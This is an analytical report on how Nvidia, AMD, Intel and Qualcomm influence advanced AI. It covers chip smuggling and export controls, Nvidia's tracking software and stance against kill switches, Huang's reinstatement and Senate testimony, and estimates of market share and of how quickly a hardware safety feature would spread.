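Nvidia's promise to invest in Anthropic does not seem to have ended their disagreement over chip exports. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and shipped them alongside live lobsters, and the next day Nvidia accused it of telling tall tales. Nvidia promised the investment six months later, and two months after that Amodei published his essay on keeping advanced chips from China.

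In a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, nearly a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it deploys the chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, OpenAI could buy $96 billion of shares for $1.6 million. AMD gave Meta a similar right in February 2026. If AMD thought either customer was training a model recklessly, withholding chips would endanger the largest orders in its history.

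In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already awarded Intel in grants. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The Commerce Department negotiated the deal, and BIS, which is part of that department, decides what Intel's factories must check before they make an advanced chip for an outside designer. Strict rules could now reduce the value of the government's shares. Nvidia also has a stake in Intel, having agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion.

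Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website from which developers download most open-weight models. Huang's argument that open models improve safety would then also support a business Nvidia owns. Nvidia would become responsible for deciding which dangerous models to take down.

### Lobbying and remarks on AI risk

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024, much less than Intel or Qualcomm. It spent several times as much in 2025, when Congress took up the chip bills. Both sums are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which at the latest rate is about $640,000 every 43 seconds. Lobbying reports leave out Huang's own meetings with the president, including one days before the administration let H20 sales resume in July 2025.

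The clearest target of this effort was the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chip firms offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. Nvidia argued that it already served American customers first and that the bill would restrict competition. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence package.

Huang has also argued publicly against warnings of catastrophe. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and in January 2026 he complained that gloomy predictions were discouraging the investment that would make AI safer. The other three firms' chief executives have been much less prominent in this debate.

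Huang could support his claim with figures, but Nvidia does not publish what it spends on safety research. Nvidia reports operating expenses of $9.2 billion last quarter, so even 1% would be $92 million. If Huang thinks the risk of catastrophe is small, he is consistent in opposing costly controls. His remarks are harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Nvidia agreed to define intolerable risks, because the company did not go on to define them.

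### From "no evidence" to an optional tool

In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling Nvidia's AI chips into China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act the same month.

There was some evidence by then. In February 2025 Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and the Commerce Department was already investigating Megaspeed. Huang may have meant that nobody had proved a case. If so, he chose his words badly, because a seller has good reason to investigate before anyone proves a case.

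Nvidia's post ruling out backdoors and kill switches followed in August. It risked a quarrel with Washington but reassured customers in China, so Nvidia's principle matched its commercial interest.

According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), when Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling. Three months later, Nvidia's trade association called tracking potentially infeasible, although Nvidia already offered software that could do the simplest part of tracking, at least for willing customers.

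### Foster's account

On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published Bill Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurances. His account made the feasibility objection look even weaker. The magazine noted that the assurances went further than anything Nvidia had said in public, and Nvidia did not comment.

Foster has an interest in the bill, but his account is plausible, because Fleet Intelligence had been on offer for almost a year. It is good evidence of what Nvidia's engineers thought possible. However, Foster said he had not asked Nvidia's representatives why the company did not adopt such tools voluntarily, so his account is poor evidence of why its managers held back.

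Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. An advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect. This requirement is much closer to the kill switch Nvidia opposes than anything in the Chip Security Act.

### The board's reversal

Huang resigned in November 2026, after press reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ran the company in his absence. On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back, but the board voted unanimously to do so six days later.

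Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell sharply the week before Huang's return and rose about 34% on the day he came back. Many technology founders had campaigned for him, and President Trump took credit for the decision. Mollman and Feldman add that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of office and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board.

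Nvidia said in its own statement that the board was satisfied with Huang's candour and, after hearing from senior levels of the US government, confident that his return posed no risk to national security. The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed, although one of its officials has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is continuing its own inquiry. The Wall Street Journal has reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

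A board cannot read classified intelligence, so it made sense to ask the government about security. But the same administration licenses Nvidia's exports, and Nvidia now owes it a favour. The directors also reinstated Huang before they had the results of the inquiry they had ordered. They may have judged his value to the company correctly, but they did not show that they would accept a falling share price until they knew what had happened.

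The board had also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security. On 23 November the board said a new chief compliance officer would report to its governance committee. A week later, the plan was for the officer to report to both the chief executive and the board. Dual reporting is common in large companies, but an officer who may have to block a sale the chief executive wants is safer answering only to the directors.

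### The compliance programme and the Senate hearing

On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The next day House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours, and two days after that he appeared before the Senate.

Beyond the tracking requirement, Nvidia said it was applying the new rules on remote access worldwide and wanted Congress to write the authority for them into law. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to limit which chips go to countries of concern and how many. Such limits would reduce the sales Huang had spent years defending. Nvidia also said it had "always" supported giving American and allied customers the first and best access to chips. It had previously said that it served Americans first, but it had fought the bill that would have made this a legal duty.

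The company has also made two changes to who handles security. A new vice-president for global intelligence leads a team that includes former government staff, and the chief security officer now reports directly to Huang. David Reber held that post when he wrote against kill switches.

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's 3 December hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee. He called the supply chain very complicated, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). In his written statement, Huang said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone. He added that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

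Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having lied about diversion. According to Mollman, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But this defence covers only one customer, and in May 2025 he had spoken about smuggling in general. A sincere belief about Megaspeed does not explain why he saw no evidence anywhere else.

Warren also asked whether Nvidia had played down the risk of Chinese military use when it applied for export licences. Huang answered that Nvidia had argued China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. This is a reasonable prediction about a cautious military, but licensing officials also need to know whether that military could use the chips if it chose to.

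The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). He told Nvidia to preserve its records. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. During the hearing, Trump wrote online that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to carry on if it found nothing important.

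### A consistent principle or a response to pressure?

Nvidia's defenders can argue that, as circumstances changed, the company kept to one principle of supporting monitoring tools that customers run and opposing switches that someone else controls. Its critics can reply that Nvidia concedes only when it has to. The main events fit one account better than the other.

| What happened | Consistent principle | Movement only under pressure |
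|---|---|---|
| August 2025: Nvidia opposes kill switches and urges Washington against location checks | Fits on switches, less well on location checks | Fits poorly, since Washington was pressing for checks, though Beijing was pressing against them |
| December 2025: it offers optional monitoring software | Fits | Fits, since the bill was already seven months old |
| March 2026: its trade association opposes a bill that accepts audits and software checks | Fits poorly | Fits, since no law yet required checks |
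| November 2026: it makes the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds | Fits in part | Fits, with the hearing three days away |

The consistent-principle account is right about kill switches. Nvidia has not offered or accepted one, even in the week when it most needed support in Congress. Making Fleet Intelligence compulsory does not let Nvidia shut down a customer's chips, because the software only reports. Foster's story also fits this account, because an engineer can think a location check is easy to build while the company believes it should not be required by law.

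Consent was part of Nvidia's original principle. Reber defended phone-finding software because people could decline it, but a Malaysian cloud company that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer decline Fleet Intelligence. The principle has narrowed to a rule that only the owner should be able to disable a chip. This is a better rule, because it stops others from shutting down a hospital's scanner while still letting a seller ask where its products are.

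On measures short of a kill switch, the timing of Nvidia's actions supports the critics. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month after the Commerce Department asked for records. It made the software compulsory less than two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect, when legislators were about to question its chief executive. The best evidence against the critics is that Nvidia built the software at all. It offered the software almost a year before making it compulsory, when no law required it, and engineers must have started work even earlier.

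The new requirement is useful even if Nvidia adopted it under pressure, but the motive helps predict what the company will do next. If Nvidia now believes in tracking, it will keep the requirement after the investigations end, refuse chips to operators that break it, and publish how many it refused. If pressure was the only cause, enforcement should weaken as Congress loses interest.

No firm has yet had to give up much income to keep the narrower rule. The rule helped Nvidia in China in August 2025, and it cost little anywhere in late 2026. It would be tested if Washington offered to reopen a large market to chips that have an off switch, or if something like Foster's licensing bill became law.

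### AMD, Intel and Qualcomm

**AMD** made the MI308 accelerator for China. When new licence requirements stopped its sales in April 2025, the company warned that they could cost it up to $800 million. That August, AMD and Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales of such chips to China, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company was ready to pay. AMD sold roughly $390 million of MI308s in China in the last quarter of 2025, and the government's share of that would be about $59 million.

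The payment had no bearing on safety. It did not make the chips any less useful to China's military, and if they were harmless, there was no security reason to hold up the sales. AMD accepted the terms because 85% of the revenue was better than none. AMD has also done less than Nvidia on tracking and has announced no counterpart to the requirement for foreign neoclouds.

**Intel** is an older and more direct example of a firm whose principle offended Chinese customers. In December 2021 it sent suppliers a letter telling them not to use labour or goods from Xinjiang, where the United States and others had accused the Chinese authorities of using forced labour. After an outcry on Chinese social media, Intel apologised and said it had meant only to comply with American law. It later removed the reference to Xinjiang from the letter on its website. China provided more than a quarter of Intel's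 revenue in 2021.

The case concerns human rights and predates Intel's current management, so it is weak evidence of the company's views on AI. But it shows how quickly a chip firm can retreat from a public statement when it meets objections in a market that large. Intel still met its legal obligations, which lends some support to those who would rather put chip firms' duties into law than rely on their promises.

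**Qualcomm**'s sales to Huawei tested the argument for selling chips widely. After the US government cut Huawei off from American chip technology in 2020, Qualcomm lobbied for permission to supply it with phone chips, arguing that foreign rivals would otherwise take business worth up to $8 billion a year. It received a licence for 4G chips that November and sold them to Huawei for several years. In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with its own 5G-capable processor, which SMIC manufactured in China. The Commerce Department withdrew Qualcomm's licence in May 2024.

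Selling American chips to Huawei therefore did not stop it from replacing them. Huawei was designing its own phone processors long before the restrictions, so even unrestricted sales might not have kept it as a customer. Qualcomm could reply that they might have, because the licence excluded 5G and so gave Huawei a strong reason to build its own chip. Qualcomm followed its principle for as long as the licence allowed, and it made money by doing so.

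## Where is the firms' influence over advanced AI greatest?

Nvidia has far more influence over advanced AI than the other three firms combined. Its influence is strongest when it decides who gets scarce chips and when it changes the software on chips it has already sold. New circuits could do more, but they take years to spread. AMD has similar powers over a much smaller share of the world's compute. Intel and Qualcomm have little influence over the training of large models, though Intel matters in server processors and chip factories, and Qualcomm in phones and cars.

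### Four tests of influence

A chip firm influences AI when its decision changes what a developer can do. Four things determine how much:

- **Share of supply:** how much of the world's AI compute the decision would affect.
- **Time to replace the firm:** how long a customer would need to get equivalent chips elsewhere.
- **Power to act alone:** whether the firm can act without a new law or the agreement of its rivals.
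- **Cost of acting:** the sales, trust or market share the firm would lose.

A firm that does poorly on one test can have little influence even if it does well on the others. For example, AMD could immediately require its customers to run tracking software, but those who disliked the requirement could buy from Nvidia instead.

### Who supplies the world's AI compute

Nvidia chips provided more than 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). They made up only about half of AI chips by number, but they are faster than average. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives each designer's shipments in the last quarter of 2025. Its figures for Google and Amazon are for the accelerators they design themselves, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium line.

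| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Such figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for most of its figures, typically spanning a factor of about two, with the least uncertainty for Nvidia and the most for Amazon. AMD and Amazon could therefore be in the wrong order, but the uncertainty is too small to put Nvidia's lead in doubt. Nvidia shipped about 13 times as much AI compute as AMD, which matches the gap in their data-centre revenue. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest designers and does not track Intel or Qualcomm.

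Some estimates of Nvidia's share are much higher. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, reports an industry estimate of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips, and Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia at about 90% of the accelerator market. These figures probably leave out most of Google's TPUs, which Google has mainly kept for its own data centres. For safety, the share of compute is the better measure, because a model trained on chips that were never for sale can be just as dangerous.

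Google has probably kept its share of the AI computing market rather than greatly increased it. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that TPU shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026. But second-quarter shipments, at about a million H100-equivalents, were hardly higher than at the end of 2025, so shipments only slightly more than doubled over the three quarters as a whole. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the whole market has been growing at almost the same rate. Nvidia still had about three-fifths of AI computing power in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026).

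### The levers compared

The table rates each lever by its effect on the most advanced models, unless an entry names another use. "Strong" means the firm could noticeably change what leading developers do. "Moderate" means it could affect only some of them, or would need help from others. The ratings are judgements based on the four tests.

| Lever | Nvidia | AMD | Intel | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
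| Chip design features | Strong but slow: about two-thirds of new compute | Weak: about 5% of new compute, and buyers could switch | Moderate: few accelerators, but Xeon processors protect models in memory | Weak: its data-centre chips are new and only for inference |
| Firmware and driver updates | Strong: they reach chips already sold, and only Nvidia can sign its firmware | Weak: few chips, and customers can edit the open-source ROCm software | Moderate: Intel can repair the protections on Xeon servers | Weak in data centres, moderate in phones and cars |
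| Allocation of scarce chips | Strong: works within months and costs little while buyers are waiting | Moderate: a useful second source, but dependent on a few large orders | Weak: laboratories can get similar products elsewhere | Weak: it has only begun shipping AI processors for data centres |
| Sales contracts | Moderate: they bind neoclouds, but the largest buyers can bargain | Weak: AMD needs OpenAI and Meta more than they need AMD | Moderate: its factories can check outside designs | Weak for laboratories, moderate for carmakers |
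| Financing | Moderate: large investments, but laboratories have other backers | Weak: it gives customers rights to its shares, which strengthens their position | Weak: it has been raising money itself | Weak: nothing on the scale of Nvidia's investments |
| Free safety tools | Weak: developers can leave them out | Weak: small models for research | Weak: tools for narrow problems | Weak: photo signing does not restrain a model |

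**Allocation** does best overall on the four tests. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can move one customer's order to the back of the queue and sell the chips to the next customer. This requires no new hardware or law. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's compute is growing 2.6-fold a year. If a laboratory's compute were growing at the same rate and all its new chips arrived six months late, it would have only about 62% of the compute it had planned for.

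Nvidia could promote safety by selling chips first to cloud companies that check their customers, or to laboratories that let outsiders test their models before release. It already accepts the idea of ranking buyers, since Huang told the Senate that America should get the most advanced chips first. But competition regulators might object if such a dominant seller ranked customers by its own view of their safety. This approach would also have the most influence over neoclouds and smaller laboratories, which have the fewest alternatives.

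**Software updates** reach chips that are already in data centres. Owners can refuse an update, but refusing becomes harder over time because new versions of CUDA usually need recent drivers. Nvidia could also limit technical support to customers who install a monitoring feature. The main drawback would be a loss of customers' trust. Nvidia would find it hard to repeat Reber's warning about hidden controls if it used an ordinary driver update to impose something that customers did not want.

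Nvidia's **contracts** cover fewer users of its chips than its market share suggests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a 2023 estimate that complete H100 servers packaged by Nvidia brought in only 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest, so Nvidia had no direct contract with many of the final users. The Fleet Intelligence requirement avoids this problem because it applies to the neocloud itself, whoever sold it the servers.

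Financing gives Nvidia more influence over neoclouds than over laboratories. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's own cloud service runs mostly on chips that Nvidia has sold to other companies and then rents back. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for both its chips and part of its rental income would find it hard to refuse a safety condition set by Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic have more choice, even though Nvidia has invested in both. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a partnership between the chip company Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide the two laboratories with more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic, closed in June.

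### How long a new feature would take to spread

A feature built into new chips does nothing about old ones, so its reach depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose the stock doubles every T months, and from some date every new chip carries the feature. After t months, the stock is 2^(t/T) times its original size. The chips without the feature are the original stock, so if nobody retires any chips, the share covered is:

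1 − 2^(−t/T)

With T = 10, the feature covers half of all compute after 10 months and three-quarters after 20.

Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth a year gives a doubling time, T, of about 8.7 months. Juniewicz and You instead measure the compute added each quarter and find that it doubles every nine months. The two measures grow at the same rate if growth is steady. Emberson's earlier estimate, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, covered the period since 2022 and included the surge after ChatGPT's release.

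| Doubling time (T) | Half covered | Three-quarters covered | 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (Emberson) | 7 months | 14 months | 23 months |
| 8.7 months (Li) | 9 months | 17 months | 29 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 33 months |
| 18 months (if the boom slows) | 18 months | 36 months | 60 months |

A slowdown in AI investment would therefore delay the feature's spread. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips.

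Designing the feature would also take 18 months to four years, according to the CNAS estimate that Ansari cites. If work began in January 2027 and took 18 months, the feature would cover half of the world's AI compute by early 2029 and 90% by late 2030. A four-year design period would push those dates back to autumn 2031 and mid-2033. The slower schedule would run past 2032, when Ansari fears that chipmaking could start to become less concentrated. CNAS allows another four years after the design is finished for the new chips to come into wide use. By then, the feature would cover about 98% of compute if the current growth rate continued.

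All these dates assume that every designer takes part. If Nvidia acted alone and kept its 65.5% share of new compute, coverage could never exceed that share, and reaching half would take 18 months from the first shipment. AMD alone could never cover more than 5%. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped 97% of the compute in the last quarter of 2025, so a rule that bound all four would cover almost everything except Huawei's chips. This is a good argument for a law or a joint agreement, because customers of a firm that acted alone could buy from its competitors.

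A large number of old chips can also lack the feature when coverage is high. Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents of American chips by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will exceed 200 million by mid-2028, the earliest date in this example for the first chips with the feature. Even when those older chips made up only 2% of the total, they would far outnumber the roughly 3,800 needed for the forbidden training run in Shavit's example.

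Old chips eventually become uncompetitive for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI calculates that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A government worried about the most capable models could wait for old chips to fall behind, but waiting would not work for smaller dangerous models, because the chips would remain useful for those until they broke.

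An update to existing chips avoids much of this delay. Petrie thought a robust version of his firmware design might take six months. If the owners of half of Nvidia's installed compute accepted such an update, it would cover about a third of the world's total. A new circuit in Nvidia's chips alone would take nearly 27 months to reach the same share, even if its design took only 18 months. The update would be easier to attack, but it could be in use almost two years earlier.

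### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers

Chip designers depend on a few suppliers that would be even harder for customers to replace than the designers themselves. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, mostly in Taiwan, though it is expanding in Arizona, Japan and Germany. If TSMC stopped production, all four would run short of chips. The other three could use some of Nvidia's capacity at TSMC if Nvidia stopped, although customers would need time to switch to their chips.

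ASML has great influence because only it makes the most advanced lithography machines, but this influence is the slowest to take effect. Factories can keep using the machines they already have, so refusing to sell them a new one reduces chip output only from the time it would have come into use. The effect can then last for many years, as Chinese chipmakers have found.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI calls this memory perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. In December 2025, a Micron executive said he had not seen such a gap between supply and demand in 25 years. By sending more memory to one chip designer than another, these firms could, within months, change how many accelerators each can make. Each memory maker has less power than TSMC or ASML because a designer it turns away can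 try the other two, though this helps little when all three have sold out.

These suppliers mainly affect how many chips exist, and have much less control over who uses the chips or what the chips can report. TSMC knows that it is making a wafer for Nvidia, but probably not which laboratory will use the finished chips. It could refuse to make a design that lacked a required feature, but the designer would still have to create it. Nvidia is therefore better placed than TSMC to apply controls that treat one laboratory differently from another, and the cloud company that rents out the chips is better placed than either.

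In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose controls on how chips are made, distributed and used. They want a worldwide "pause button" that could halt the largest training runs, and argue that it would need limits built into hardware, records of where chips go and binding laws. Nvidia could provide much of the hardware and many of the records, but only governments could pass the laws.

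Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU chips, while Broadcom does the detailed physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. A government that wanted a feature in every accelerator would therefore have to deal with Google and Broadcom as well as Nvidia and AMD.

### What weakens Nvidia's position

Nvidia's largest customers are also the most able to stop buying from it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned more than any other company, mainly because of its own chips.

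Other companies now want Google's TPUs too. *Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that over two days in October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so these commitments equal about ten years of spending at that rate. OpenAI has also designed an inference chip with Broadcom, which has begun shipping it.

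A customer that could switch chip suppliers has bargaining power even before it switches. SemiAnalysis argues that buyers benefit from adopting Google's TPUs "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia will offer a better price to keep them. The threat of switching would also work against a safety condition. If Nvidia told OpenAI to accept an outside inspector or wait for its chips, OpenAI could move some of its work to Google's or AMD's chips.

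Moving to Google would also give control of the chips to a company that trains advanced models itself. Google DeepMind uses TPUs for both training and inference, so even a perfect check in Nvidia's chips would miss much of its work. Google could add a similar check to TPUs, but it would then be designing the check on its own laboratory. Outside testing is therefore more important for Google's chips than for Nvidia's, because Nvidia's own models are well behind the leading ones.

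Huawei's accelerators are outside the American firms' control. They supply little of the world's compute now, but if a feature on American chips drove Chinese buyers to Huawei, those buyers would have chips that no American firm could update or trace.

### What sustains it

Most customers stay with Nvidia because of its software. Koh notes that moving code off CUDA is a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster.

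Research papers show that researchers are slow to change the chips they use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that mentions in the open literature of accelerators from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in data centres, rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026. But papers mentioned Apple's chips 998 times, more than twice as often as AMD's. These counts reflect academic work better than work at the largest laboratories, which publish little about their hardware.

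Software lock-in is probably weakest at the few laboratories most likely to train a dangerous new model. A company spending tens of billions of dollars a year on compute can afford engineers to rewrite its code for TPUs, while a university department or a small neocloud usually can't. Lock-in therefore strengthens Nvidia's influence over thousands of ordinary users more than its influence over those laboratories.

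Scarcity has more effect on the leading laboratories. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A laboratory short of capacity wants Nvidia's chips as well as Google's TPUs, so it still depends on Nvidia even if it has access to TPUs. Nvidia has also secured advanced production capacity at TSMC, and even Google and Amazon still spend heavily on Nvidia's products, according to Huxiu. The same article puts Nvidia's profit margin at about 75%, some 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. Customers would be unlikely to pay such high prices if they could easily buy enough chips elsewhere.

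The chip shortage could end much sooner than software lock-in, if new factories caught up with demand or investment in AI fell. Nvidia's influence over the leading laboratories is therefore probably near its peak, and a safety condition would be easier to impose now than if chips became plentiful.

### Where Intel and Qualcomm matter

Intel's influence comes mainly from its Xeon processors, because confidential computing depends on the processor as well as the GPU. Intel could make theft harder without selling any accelerators, for example by designing processors to resist the cheap physical attack that TEE.fail demonstrated. Xeon competes with AMD's EPYC and Nvidia's Vera processors.

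Intel's factories could give it more influence over advanced AI than its chips do. If American designers moved some production from TSMC to Intel, Intel could check each design for any features the law required before making it. A plant in the United States would also be easier for American inspectors to visit. For now, much of Intel Foundry's work is for Intel itself, so this influence depends on winning large outside customers.

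Qualcomm would gain influence if capable models became small enough to run on phones. If the compute needed to run a model fell 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, a model that now needs 100 times a phone's computing power could run on that phone in about five years, provided the phone also had enough memory. Cloud companies could then no longer see who was using the model or refuse to serve them, and export controls on data-centre chips would not restrict its use. Qualcomm could build protected space for guardrails into its chips, but phone makers would decide whether to use it and could buy from other chip firms.

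Qualcomm can test its driver-assistance system for cars together with its chip and fix faults that a seller of accelerators would never see. If tests showed that the system often missed cyclists in the dark, Qualcomm could delay the release until it had fixed the problem.
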